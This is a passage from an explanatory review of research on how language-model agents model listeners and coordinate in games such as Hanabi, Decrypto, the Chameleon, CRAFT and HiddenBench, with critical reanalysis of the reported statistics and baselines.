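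Wasted messages help explain the result. Agents that could only tell spent a third of their turns repeating clues that one of the two had already shared, even though the program that wrote their example games tracked what each player had said in order to avoid repeats. As with Andreas and Klein's caption writer, imitating good messages didn't teach the models to account for the listener. Agents that could only ask rarely repeated themselves, partly because the rules let them share a clue only in reply to a question.

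Some questions also went unanswered or were unnecessary. When agents could both tell and ask, 13% of questions got no answer, and 15% were about objects whose location the asker already knew. For agents that could only ask, the figures were 10% and 13%. Agents that could do both rarely asked. The published rates imply that they shared clues in about 23% of their turns and asked questions in about 2%.

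Telling should have been faster than asking, since Peng and colleagues note that volunteering a clue often gave shorter solutions when their planning program played. They added slower examples so that the models would see enough questions. However, the planning program knew exactly what each player had already heard. In the simple calculation with the yellow block, telling beats asking only if the speaker is useful more than half the time, but at most 40% of the clues these agents shared were new to the conversation.

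Results with a simpler checker, which only filtered out pointless messages, support the same conclusion. The checker raised the success rate of agents that could only tell from 37% to 46%, but made no real difference to agents that could only ask. The tellers gained from an outside record of the conversation, while agents in the other group already knew what to share from the questions they received.

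In one exception, Llama 3.1 won 84.7% of games when it didn't reason in writing and couldn't communicate, more than any version that could communicate but lacked the checker. The game rejects wrong placements, so a silent agent can keep trying bins until one works. An agent may therefore succeed often in this game without understanding its partner.

Thirty people then played 12 games each with the trained agents, all of which used the checker. They won 92% of games with the agent that could tell and ask, 91% with the silent one, 88% with the one that could only ask and 78% with the one that could only tell. On the hardest games, with eight objects, the win rate with the tell-only agent fell to 47%. Peng and colleagues suggest that useful telling is harder to learn than asking because the speaker has to infer what its partner already knows, whereas an agent that asks a question only has to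 know what it is missing.

The silent agent took about as many steps as the one that could tell and ask, but it made nearly twice as many rejected placements (3.6 per game versus 1.9). People also found it the most confusing of the four agents. Although it never replied, they sent it about three messages per game, as many as they sent to the agent that could tell and ask.

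## Games in which hints are scarce or overheard

A limit on hints prevents a speaker from sending everything, which was the winning strategy in AsymPuzl. The speaker must instead work out which fact will help this partner now. Letting an opponent listen in also forces a choice, because saying more helps the opponent too.

### Choosing a hint in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five people. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card it adds, up to 25. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

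- **Play a card.** If the card isn't the next one its stack needs, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when all three are gone.
- **Discard a card.** This earns back one hint.
- **Give a hint.** The team starts with eight. A hint names one colour or one number and points out every matching card in a teammate's hand.

The game also ends when the deck runs out, after everyone has had a last turn.

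Suppose no stack has been started and a partner holds a red 1, a red 4, a green 2, a blue 3 and a white 5. The hint "one" is an actionable message because it points only to the red 1, which the partner can safely play since any 1 can start a stack. The hint "red" is not actionable because it points to two cards, only one of which is playable. If the partner can see no other red cards, it should give each of the two a 30% chance of being a 1, since three of the ten red cards are 1s.

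Now suppose the partner already knows which card is the 1, and the blue and green stacks have been started. Repeating "one" wouldn't help the partner tell whether its 1 is playable. If it has seen no 1s except the two on the table, nine of the other 13 are red, yellow or white, so the card has about a 69% chance of being playable. After the hint "red", the partner would know that it is, and wouldn't confuse it with the red 4, which it knows isn't a 1. A ToM listener that scored hints by the partner's likely next move would switch from "one" to "red", but only if it had kept track of the earlier hint.

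### What hinters expect their partners to understand

In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 14 models play Hanabi in teams of five. Whenever an agent gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and how it expected the recipient to interpret the hint. The recipient wrote down its actual interpretation. After the game, another language model compared these statements and gave two scores. The *first-order* score measures how well the recipient's interpretation matched the hinter's reason. The *second-order* score measures how well the hinter predicted that interpretation, so it directly tests the hinter's ToM listener.

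The table shows five of the models. (Liang and colleagues give game scores on a 100-point scale, converted here to Hanabi's usual 25.)

| Model | Game score, out of 25 | First-order score, out of 100 | Second-order score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.5 | 87 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1 | 84 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B | 7.1 | 84 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8 | 82 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 62 | 21 |

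First-order scores correlated more strongly with game results (0.76) than second-order scores did (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's hints matters more for teamwork than predicting how a partner will interpret yours.

The correlations don't fully support that conclusion, because stronger models tend to do better on every measure. Llama 3.3 70B also predicted its partners slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 did, yet scored less than a quarter as many points. A recipient can understand a hint perfectly and still gain nothing from it, for instance if it points to a 4 that nobody can play yet.

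All 14 models scored at least 11 points lower on the second-order measure than on the first-order one. A hinter that repeated its own reason as its prediction would have scored about the same on both, assuming the judge applied the same standard. The models' attempts to imagine the recipient's view were therefore less accurate than assuming that the recipient would understand what they meant.

### How language models compare with good players

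Game scores depend heavily on what the agents are given to read. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player games, compared with 6 in an earlier benchmark. Its scores in the 2026 study also did not show the usual decline in larger teams.

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies, with ten games for each team size. They used three set-ups:

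- In *Watson*, agents see the state of the game and what hints have told each player about their cards.
- *Sherlock* adds a list of what each card could still be from its holder's point of view, along with advice on strategy and an instruction to calculate probabilities.
- *Mycroft* takes away the record of what teammates know. Each agent has to work this out and keep its own notes from turn to turn.

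Even the minimal Watson set-up includes each teammate's knowledge, because agents gave redundant hints without it.

Models that reason at length before answering, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally scored above 13, and the others scored below 10. The best averages were about 15 to 18. Agents trained specifically for Hanabi do better. The best exceed 23 when playing with copies of themselves, and R3D2, the text-based agent introduced in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), scores at least 20 in teams of two to four and about 18 in teams of five. Experienced people score roughly 18 to 23. The best language models were at about the lower quartile of 80,699 games that people logged on a board-game website. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may well score higher.

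Having to keep their own notes lowered the scores of all four models that Ramesh and colleagues tested in Mycroft. Compared with Sherlock, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower, Grok-3-mini 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 each. A judge model also compared two of the models' notes with the game's records, rating Grok-3-mini's notes 0.46 out of 1 and o4-mini's 0.25. o3 had shown a similar weakness in the persuasion game.

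A model may still fail to use a complete record. Ramesh and colleagues reproduce the opening move of a small model, Qwen3-4B, whose partner held a yellow 1 and a white 1. No stack had been started, and the prompt stated that the partner had received no hints. The model considered hinting "one", which would have made both cards playable, but rejected it as redundant because the partner "already" knew its own cards. It hinted "three" instead. This is a case of the curse of knowledge, because the model treated its partner as if it could also see the cards.

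After training on games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini, the same model hinted "one" in that position, and its partner played a 1. But imitation raised the model's average score by only about a fifth. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded moves that o3 had rated highly, raised the average from 4.8 to 12.3 in Sherlock and from 1.7 to 8.3 in Mycroft. This put a very small model about three points behind o4-mini.

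The training may have taught the model good Hanabi habits rather than a general ability to model listeners. The model's win rate also rose from about 61% to 72% in a game where ten agents propose numbers that must add up to a hidden total. But those agents never exchange messages and learn only whether their total was too high or too low, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model got better at choosing hints.

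### When an outsider hears the hint

In Hanabi, everyone who hears a hint is on the same side, but the party game The Chameleon has one outsider, the chameleon. Players see a list of words, and everyone except the chameleon knows which word is secret. Each player who knows the word gives a clue to show the others that they know it, while the chameleon tries to work it out.

Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SNEAK*, turned this into a test with a single message. A model sees up to 12 words, such as types of animal, and writes a clue of one to five words about the secret one. A simulated ally who knows the secret has to pick out the clue from among five decoys written without knowledge of the secret. A simulated chameleon, who doesn't know the secret, has to guess the word from the clue. *Utility* measures the ally's success and *leakage* the chameleon's, both adjusted so that guessing at random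 scores zero. The clue's overall score is:

score = utility × (1 − leakage)

Under this formula, a clue that is equally clear to both listeners scores at most 25%, because its utility and leakage both equal p and its score is p(1 − p). One model's clue for "dog" was "fetch", which the ally always recognised and the chameleon almost always decoded, so it scored 0.1%. A better clue uses the fact that the ally only has to check whether the clue fits a known word, while the chameleon has to find the word. "Rabbit" works well for "hat" because the link to a magician's trick is easy to recognise but hard to guess.

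| Source of the clue | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (best of three clues) | 91% | 34% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92% | 59% | 35% |
| Synonym for the category | 31% | 8% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 69% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 50% | 21% |
| Synonym for the secret word | 76% | 71% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 12% | 10% |

(The scores are averages over individual clues, so they don't equal the product of the averages.)

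Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse than a program that only paraphrased the category's name. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, its clues became clearer to both its partner and the eavesdropper. Its utility rose to 84% and its leakage to 68%, so its score was almost unchanged at 22%.

The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks. Avsian and Heck counted only the best of three people's clues for each of 117 words, while each model had one attempt at each of 1,394. The instructions for people also said that an outsider would be trying to guess the word and that naming its most distinctive feature could give it away. The models' instructions didn't mention an outsider. They said to "strongly hint" at the word and to look for a property that set it apart from the others, so a model that wrote "fetch" was following them quite well.

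Models also leak secrets in the full game. In *SocialGym* (2026), five of ten models sometimes gave the secret word as their clue. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did, but in the later discussion GPT-5-mini said the word in 70% of games and GPT-4o in 96%. They apparently accounted for the outsider when choosing a clue but not when explaining whom they suspected.

### Decrypto and the eavesdropper who learns

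*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts the board game Decrypto for three players. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as 1 star, 2 jazz, 3 thunder and 4 plane. Each turn, Alice receives a secret code of three different digits and gives one hint for each digit. For the code 2-3-4, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and Eve, the eavesdropper, then guess the code separately. Everyone learns the answer after each turn, so Eve's guesses can improve over time.

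Eve never sees the keywords, but she sees which digit each past hint referred to. If "lightning" and "Zeus" both stood for 3, she can expect another word about storms to mean 3 as well. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they survive eight turns. The hint that would help Bob most, such as "storm" for "thunder", soon becomes the one that helps Eve most, so Alice has to keep track of what each of them can infer.

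People won four of ten games against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve, while teams of language models rarely survived against model eavesdroppers. When Lupu and colleagues replayed the people's games with a model in Bob's place, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 17% and no other model won more than 7%. Ten games is a small sample, and the human Alices had written their hints for another person. But the models read the same hints as the human Bobs, so the difference must come from how they interpreted them. Llama 3.1 8B did no better after extra training on theory-of-mind stories.

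In another experiment, the researchers asked Alice to predict Eve's guess. Eve found the code on about 52% of turns, but nearly all the models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, predicted that she would find it almost every time. They did so even on the first turn, when Eve had no past hints and only a 1 in 24 chance. A reminder that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference. The exception was the older Llama 3.1 70B, which answered that Eve could only guess at first.

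Llama was less accurate at predicting Eve's exact guess, but that measure is misleading here because a model that ignored Eve and always named the true code would be right 52% of the time. The models' choices are also inconsistent with their predictions. If Alice expected Eve to break the code, she should have given different hints.

### From fixed hints to ordinary language

Hanabi's hints can't be badly worded. A player can't misread "red" the way a Builder in the block puzzle can misread "second level", so a bad hint must come from a bad choice of what to tell the partner. This makes Hanabi a cleaner test of that choice than the block puzzle. A low overall score is harder to interpret, because some models also misunderstood the rules. One played a green 5 on a stack that had only reached 2 and expected to gain three points.

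High scores are ambiguous too, because experienced players use conventions that give hints extra meaning. Two players might agree that a hint about several cards always refers to the newest one. The hint "red" could then be as useful as the hint "one". Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much players convey beyond the literal hint. For each card played, they calculated the probability of failure from the hints and visible cards alone, then compared it with what happened. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted, while pairs of simple rule-based programs failed about as often as predicted.

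Some of the human advantage may come from reasoning about why a partner chose a particular hint, as the pragmatic listener does in the RSA model. But the players came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, and a language model may have read them. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes tests that put one such set of conventions in the models' prompts. Two agents that have memorised the same rules can coordinate very well without working out anything about each other.

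Decrypto shows how well a shared code can work without theory of mind. Lupu and colleagues built simple players that chose hints using a table of similarities between words. A pair using the same table could play almost perfectly, but pairs with different tables failed badly when they used more distant associations. In one table, "oil" was the 50th closest word to "fire", while in the other it wasn't among the closest thousand.

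Language models often assume they share a code with a partner when they don't. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Without an agreed meaning for the light, Bob's guess averages zero points, so it is better to show him the animal and guarantee a net gain of 5. Gemini 3 Pro instead decided that "on" naturally meant a cat, while GPT-5.2 decided it meant a dog.

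When GPT-5.2 learned that its partner was a copy of itself, it paid to show the animal only about 5% of the time, down from 75%. It then turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 paid more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol paid far less often than GPT-5.2.

In open language, a speaker can do what these games forbid and state its convention, as o3 did in the maze when it explained that the row came first. But the speaker still has to realise that its partner might read the signal differently, and neither Gemini 3 Pro nor GPT-5.2 acted on that possibility. The mistakes most likely to carry over therefore seem to be those about what a listener knows, such as Qwen's belief that its partner could see its own cards. Hiding meaning from an eavesdropper matters much less to a Director,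 because its colleagues all want the Builder to understand.

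## Several speakers and one listener

A Director's job is harder when teammates are also speaking to its partner, even if everyone shares the same goal. Besides working out what the partner lacks, the Director has to account for what the others will supply, even though some of them may not have spoken yet.

In an invented version of the block puzzle, all three Directors can see the finished structure and want the Builder to place a yellow block. The block may be large or small, on the first or second layer, and in the left or right corner, so eight moves are possible. Each Director can state only one fact. If one says "large", another "second layer" and the third "left corner", the Builder knows which move to make. If all three say "large", the Builder has to guess among the four remaining moves.

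Each "large" message is true and clear. It is also as useful as any other single fact, because on its own it doubles the Builder's chance of a correct move. The team fails only because the three messages overlap, which nobody could detect by reading just one of them.

### The joint listener

Nath and colleagues designed CRAFT, their text version of the puzzle, around this problem. They start from Nguyen's formula for a single speaker and replace its ToM listener with a *joint listener*. This is a model of one Builder who combines the messages of several Directors:

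L_joint(z | u₁, u₂, u₃, c) ∝ exp(λ₁R₁(u₁) + λ₂R₂(u₂) + λ₃R₃(u₃))

Here z is what the three Directors together want the Builder to understand, and c is what everyone can see, namely the board and the conversation so far. R₁ measures how much progress the first Director's message u₁ brings about, and λ₁ is the weight that the Builder gives to that Director. (R also depends on the board and the finished structure, which the notation here leaves out.)

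Their main theorem describes the best policy π for the whole team:

π(u₁, u₂, u₃ | z, c) ∝ S₁(u₁ | z₁, c₁) × S₂(u₂ | z₂, c₂) × S₃(u₃ | z₃, c₃) × L_joint(z | u₁, u₂, u₃, c)

S₁ is the first Director's base speaker, z₁ is what that Director sees missing from its own wall, and c₁ is its private context, including its picture and its colleagues' messages. The team should favour a set of messages when each Director would be likely to produce its own message and the whole set conveys the joint intention. With only one Director, the formula reduces to Nguyen's.

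The short proof assumes that the three base speakers choose independently given the shared context, so their probabilities multiply, and then multiplies the result by the joint listener. The theorem therefore mostly spells out what Nath and colleagues mean by an optimal team, and does not predict how language models will behave.

They conclude that each Director should supply exactly what the Builder needs and the other Directors haven't provided. They also add a fourth failure to Nguyen's three, in which every Director does its part well but together they leave the Builder unable to find a correct move. The yellow block example is such a failure, but their formula can't represent it. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the joint listener splits into three listeners, each scoring one message without regard to the other two.

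In the example, let R be the logarithm of the factor by which a message alone raises the Builder's chance of success, which is log 2 for every fact. With all the weights set to 1, the formula multiplies the starting chance of 1/8 by 2 × 2 × 2 and predicts certain success. This is correct for three different facts, but the formula predicts the same when "large" is said three times, and the true chance is then 1/4.

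A listener that reads the messages together would fix this. The value of the third message would then be what it adds to the other two:

log L(z | u₁, u₂, u₃, c) − log L(z | u₁, u₂, c)

Saying "large" a third time adds nothing, while saying "left corner" after "large" and "second layer" adds log 2. Nath and colleagues describe this rule in their text, but in their formula a Director can react to its colleagues only through its base speaker, whose context includes their earlier messages.

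### What happens in a game of CRAFT

In each game, three copies of one language model play the Directors, and GPT-4o mini always plays the Builder. Nath and colleagues tested 15 Director models. Eight have public weights: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and four sizes of Qwen2.5. The other seven, which they call frontier models, are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

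Every model played one game on each of the same 20 structures. Each game started from an empty board and lasted up to 20 turns. A finished structure filled between 21 and 25 cells. On each turn, one to three Directors, picked at random, spoke one after another. Each had a personality, such as "cautious" or "assertive", to keep the messages from all sounding alike.

The Builder reads the turn's messages and a list of up to five moves that a program has already checked against the finished structure. It is told to choose the move a Director seems to be describing, or to ask a question if none fits. Nath and colleagues added the list so that a failure would reflect the Directors' messages and not the Builder's poor grasp of the structure.

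*Progress* is their main score. It averages three measures of how closely the board matches the finished structure, the strictest of which is completion, the share of cells with the right block on the right layer. (For most models, the published components average three to five points more than the published progress, so some of the figures may come from different calculations.)

GPT-4o mini also acts as three automatic graders, answering yes, no or unclear to a list of questions:

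- *Spatial grounding* covers the private reasoning that a Director writes before its message. Has the Director found a missing block, and does it have the right layer and size?
- *Mind modelling* covers each public message. Does it add something new, reflect what the Builder already knows, and draw on what only this Director can see?
- *Pragmatic sufficiency* covers all the messages of a turn together. Could a sensible Builder find a correct move from them alone?

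The table shows seven of the 15 models and the two group averages. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Directors | Progress | Spatial grounding | Mind modelling | Pragmatic sufficiency | Turns with an attempted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.675 | 0.669 | 0.237 | 0.356 | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.631 | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.509 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.792 | 0.706 | 0.492 | 28% |
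| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.419 | 0.142 | 0.334 | 0.617 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.312 | 0.937 | 0.787 | 0.481 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.285 | 0.910 | 0.775 | 0.444 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.257 | 0.819 | 0.597 | 0.481 | 54% |
| Frontier average (7) | 0.387 | 0.829 | 0.642 | 0.452 | 40% |
| Open-weight average (8) | 0.525 | 0.658 | 0.502 | 0.499 | 24% |

The frontier models reasoned better about their own walls and wrote messages that the grader rated higher, but their teams built less. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, made more than twice as much progress as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

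### Taking blocks away

Nath and colleagues attribute the difference to removals. The board starts empty, so removing a block makes sense only after a mistake. Placements made up 95.4% of the moves on the Builder's lists, yet with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the Directors, the Builder tried to remove a block on more than half of its turns. Low-scoring teams tried removals early in the game, before they had made many mistakes.

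One game with Qwen2.5 32B shows a "correction spiral". A large orange block lay on the second layer, partly on top of a large blue one. The left Director asked the Builder to remove the orange block from the "bottom layer", and the far Director also asked it to remove an orange block from the bottom corner. On turns 10, 13 and 14, the Builder tried to pull a block from underneath, which the rules forbid. By turn 14, the right Director, which couldn't see the orange block, was endorsing the request. Throughout, the Builder's list included a small green block it could place.

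The left and far Directors both named the wrong layer, so this example shows how agreement can make a mistake worse, not how good messages can fail together. Under its prompt, the Builder had to act first on any block or position that two or more Directors agreed on. It therefore treated a repeated message as a vote, although repetition is worthless to the ideal joint listener unless it carries new information.

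Nath and colleagues then looked for the cause of the removals. They define the *remove gap* as how much more often the Builder tried to remove blocks than its list required. Across the 15 models, the gap accounted for 60.9% of the variation in progress. Scores on one mind-modelling question, about whether a message uses what only that Director can see, accounted for 33.0%, and higher scores went with less progress. Together, the two measures accounted for 63.3%, barely more than the gap alone.

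This is a *mediation analysis*, which tests whether one factor affects an outcome through another. Nath and colleagues interpret the result as a causal chain in which a Director that makes good use of its own view notices errors that its colleagues can't see and asks for corrections. Three such Directors ask for different corrections, and the team runs out of turns.

### A Builder that ignored everyone

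The list of checked moves makes all these scores hard to interpret. A Builder that ignored the Directors and picked any move from its list on every turn would have outscored the best real team, which was directed by Gemini 3 Flash and reached 71.6% completion. From an empty board, each of those moves would fill at least one cell correctly, and a correct partial structure always has a correct next block. After 20 turns, at least 20 of the 21 to 25 cells would be right, which is at least 80% completion in every game and about 86% on average. Large blocks fill two cells each, so they would raise the score further.

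Nath and colleagues report no baseline without messages or with random choices in their main results or appendices. This calculation suggests that such a baseline would have beaten all 15 models. The Directors' messages could hardly help a Builder that already had a list of correct moves, but they could lead it away from the list. Progress correlated at 0.96 with how often the Builder took a listed move, so it largely measures how rarely the messages led the Builder away from the list.

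Vague messages and silence do little harm under these conditions. Nath and colleagues checked which Directors the Builder credited for its correct moves. Directors whose messages were empty, cut off, raw board data or near copies of another Director's received 21% of those credits in the games with Gemini 3 Flash and 34% in the games with DeepSeek-V2-Lite. DeepSeek-V2-Lite almost never reasoned correctly about its own wall, but its Builder still made a correct move on 71% of the turns when the list had one. Nath and colleagues conclude that individual skill is necessary but not sufficient for coordination, though DeepSeek-V2-Lite's results cast doubt on whether this game requires that skill.

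A precise message, however, can lose points. The bottom layer of an empty board has up to nine cells to fill, and the list holds at most five moves, so a Director might ask for a correct block that isn't on it. The Builder was then supposed to ask a question, but it did so at most once in roughly 400 turns with each model.

A later experiment by VanderHoeven and colleagues in the same simulator also suggests that talking hurt performance. A lone Builder with every picture and a list of checked moves completed 92 to 93% of the structure, while teams in which everyone could see every picture but Directors gave the instructions completed 40 to 46%. The lone Builder could see what it was building, so this experiment doesn't provide the missing baseline either.

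### Do better communicators make worse teams?

Nath and colleagues conclude more broadly that individual communication and team success can move in opposite directions. Their data support this only weakly, even setting aside the Builder's list.

Fifteen models are a small sample, and four of them are sizes of the same Qwen model. Welch's t-test on the published averages, which counts each model once, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference in progress between the two groups and about the same for the difference in mind modelling, so neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05. The correlation between mind modelling and progress is −0.60 across all 15 models, but without Gemini 3 Flash it weakens to −0.50 and is no longer statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash made the most progress but had the lowest mind-modelling score, so it is poor support for the view that frontier models are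 the better communicators. GPT-4o doesn't fit the conclusion either, since it did well on both measures.

The mediation analysis has the same weakness. Nath and colleagues call the mediation complete because, after controlling for the remove gap, the correlation between using one's own view and progress is −0.247 and not significant. With 15 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.69 to +0.33, so a strong direct effect remains possible. They also report a correlation of −0.970 between the gap and progress among the seven frontier models, with a p-value of 0.006. That p-value fits a sample of five rather than seven, and the published figures for all seven models give a correlation of −0.93.

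Causation could also run the other way. Poor progress could lead Directors to notice more errors and ask for more removals, because the board has more mistakes on it. Some of the link between removals and progress is arithmetic, because a team that spends ten of its 20 turns removing blocks has only ten left for placing them.

The two groups of models also played under different conditions, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those conditions from differences in skill. The open-weight models had 512 tokens for their reasoning and message together, while the frontier models had 2,000 or 3,000. Nath and colleagues sampled the frontier models' replies with some randomness and the open-weight models' replies with none. A higher token limit should help a Director if anything, but it also lets the Director list more things that look wrong.

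Nath and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's answers only with those of GPT-4o, a stronger model from the same company, and no person checked either grader. The two models agreed on 68% of the mind-modelling questions. They agreed 72% of the time on the question about using one's own view, but only 36% of the time on whether a message showed awareness of what the Builder already knew. That 36% is barely better than chance once the overall mix of answers is taken into account, and the question about the Builder's knowledge comes closest to testing the speaker's ToM listener.

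Pragmatic sufficiency scores fell sharply on turns when the Builder failed to take a listed move, while the other two grades hardly changed. Nath and colleagues take this as evidence that success depends on the group's messages as a whole. But the grader was also given the Builder's own account of its move, so it may have marked the messages down because that account revealed that the turn had gone wrong.

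The prompt also did little to encourage Directors to coordinate. It told them to reason only from their own perspective, and their example messages dealt with one wall at a time, so low scores may partly reflect obedience to the prompt. Most of the models, including several in the frontier group, are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

The experiment does establish the narrower point that a team can waste its turn even when a message is accurate, specific and new. To find out whether better communicators coordinate worse, researchers would need to hold the model fixed and change its messages, for instance by blocking requests for removals that the board doesn't call for. They would also need to take the list of correct moves away from the Builder.

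### Repetition and silence in ordinary teams

Most teams of language models discuss a question and settle on an answer, rather than building with blocks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 such discussions that ended in a wrong answer. The teams had three to seven agents, mostly open models such as Llama, Mistral and GPT-OSS, and worked on problems in medicine, finance, programming and other fields. A language model labelled what had gone wrong, often giving one discussion several labels. On a sample, its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

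Only 186 discussions, or about 6%, had "low-signal" contributions. These include blank replies and abstentions as well as messages that repeated a colleague, so the number with repetition is lower. In 29 discussions, under 1%, an agent held relevant information and didn't pass it on clearly. Another 300 involved evidence or a tool's result that agents ignored or didn't share, and 393 involved roles or access rights that left agents short of information or poorly coordinated. Agreeing too early was far more common, at 60%.

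Low-signal contributions became more common in large teams. They appeared in 14.7% of failed discussions with seven agents, compared with 4.4% of the others. Larger teams were also less likely to adopt the correct answer when only a minority started with it. The minority prevailed in 7.9% of all three-agent discussions but only 2.5% of seven-agent ones, while the share in which the group overrode it rose from 11.4% to 17.7%.

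These counts probably understate how often agents withhold facts. In most of the discussions, every agent received the same question and much the same material, so they had little private information to withhold. The counts also don't show that poor messages caused the failures. Communication errors were more common in a sample of successful discussions, at 35% compared with 18%, though the labelling method for that sample picked up more minor problems.

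Agents in ordinary teams often don't mention their colleagues' messages. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, classified the contents of 41,330 conversations among three copies of Qwen2.5 32B. When the set-up assigned agents to opposing sides, 21 to 50% of messages referred directly to a colleague's answer or reasoning. When every agent instead revised its answer after reading the others', the figure was about 1% or less on general questions and 5 to 30% on mathematics. These figures are only a rough sign of how much agents listen, because an agent can take a message into account without mentioning it.

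### Facts that only one member knows

A direct test of withheld facts must give each agent something that the others need. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* does this with *HiddenBench*, a benchmark of 65 group decisions. It uses a design from social psychology called a hidden profile, in which the facts that everyone knows point to a wrong choice and the facts that only individual members know point to the right one.

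In one task, four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate. West City lies across a bridge and has hotels ready. East Town lies beyond a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. Everyone knows all this. Each leader also knows one more fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
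- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together, the first two facts rule out the bridge and the other two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

This is harder for a speaker than the block puzzle in one respect. A Director knows that its picture is private and roughly what the picture is useful for. The leader who knows the river's height has no such guidance. A river that is still below the bridge sounds like good news to anyone who doesn't know about the dam, so the leader would need to know its colleagues' facts to judge what its own would add.

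The agents also didn't know that their information differed, and their prompt limited each message to one or two sentences. Team accuracy averaged 30.1% across the 15 models but varied widely. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 67.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% for a single copy given every fact. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the gap between the team and the single copy was 75 points. Discussion didn't help GPT-5 nano at all.

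People find these tasks hard too. The researchers ran three of them with 24 groups of four. When the facts were split among the group, 12.5% of participants chose correctly before talking and 38.5% did afterwards, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all the facts. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion therefore helped people and GPT-4.1 by similar amounts, but both still did much worse than with full information.

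The researchers tested whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them by having a program add everything an agent knew to its opening message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them. A "secretary" agent that summarised what the others had already said raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 24.1%, because a summary can't include a fact that nobody has mentioned.

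Asking agents to share information worked less well than forcing them to. On three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.7% when its prompt explained that members had different information, and to 46.7% when the prompt told them to share everything. The limit of one or two sentences may have kept agents from sharing everything, since each had about eight facts.

Bigger teams did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in teams of three agents but made almost no difference in teams of seven. The researchers take this as a sign that coordination gets harder as teams grow, but the tasks get harder too, because each new member holds another fact that the team needs. If each fact had an 80% chance of being mentioned, a team of three would mention all its facts 51% of the time and a team of seven only 21%. The actual scores were 51% and 2%, so the extra facts probably explain some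 of the decline but not all. The trend is also uneven, with six agents doing better than five, and there were only five tasks for each of the larger team sizes.

Results from small sets of tasks can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.9% on the three handmade tasks, 55.0% on all 65, and 17.3% on the 18 that included the handmade ones. Forced sharing has a large enough effect to show up despite such variation, but smaller differences may not.

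A simple procedure recovered most of the loss. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two facts relevant to the decision and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, accuracy rose to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74.3% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had scored 4.3% without the procedure. Nobody told the agents which of their facts were private, so the procedure led them to share the decisive ones without having to work out what the others didn't know.

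## When the listener can act on an instruction

Stating the right facts helps only if the listener can use them to choose the right move. VanderHoeven and colleagues, who restated Grice's maxims as conditions on a Director's message, studied this step in the CRAFT simulator. They combined the maxims into a definition of an instruction that a Builder can act on, then tested whether breaking each maxim leads to worse moves.

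### Two conditions for an actionable instruction

The definition compares three sets of facts. U is what the instruction states, D is what the Director's picture shows, and W is what is already true on the board. An instruction is *fully actionable* if it meets two conditions:

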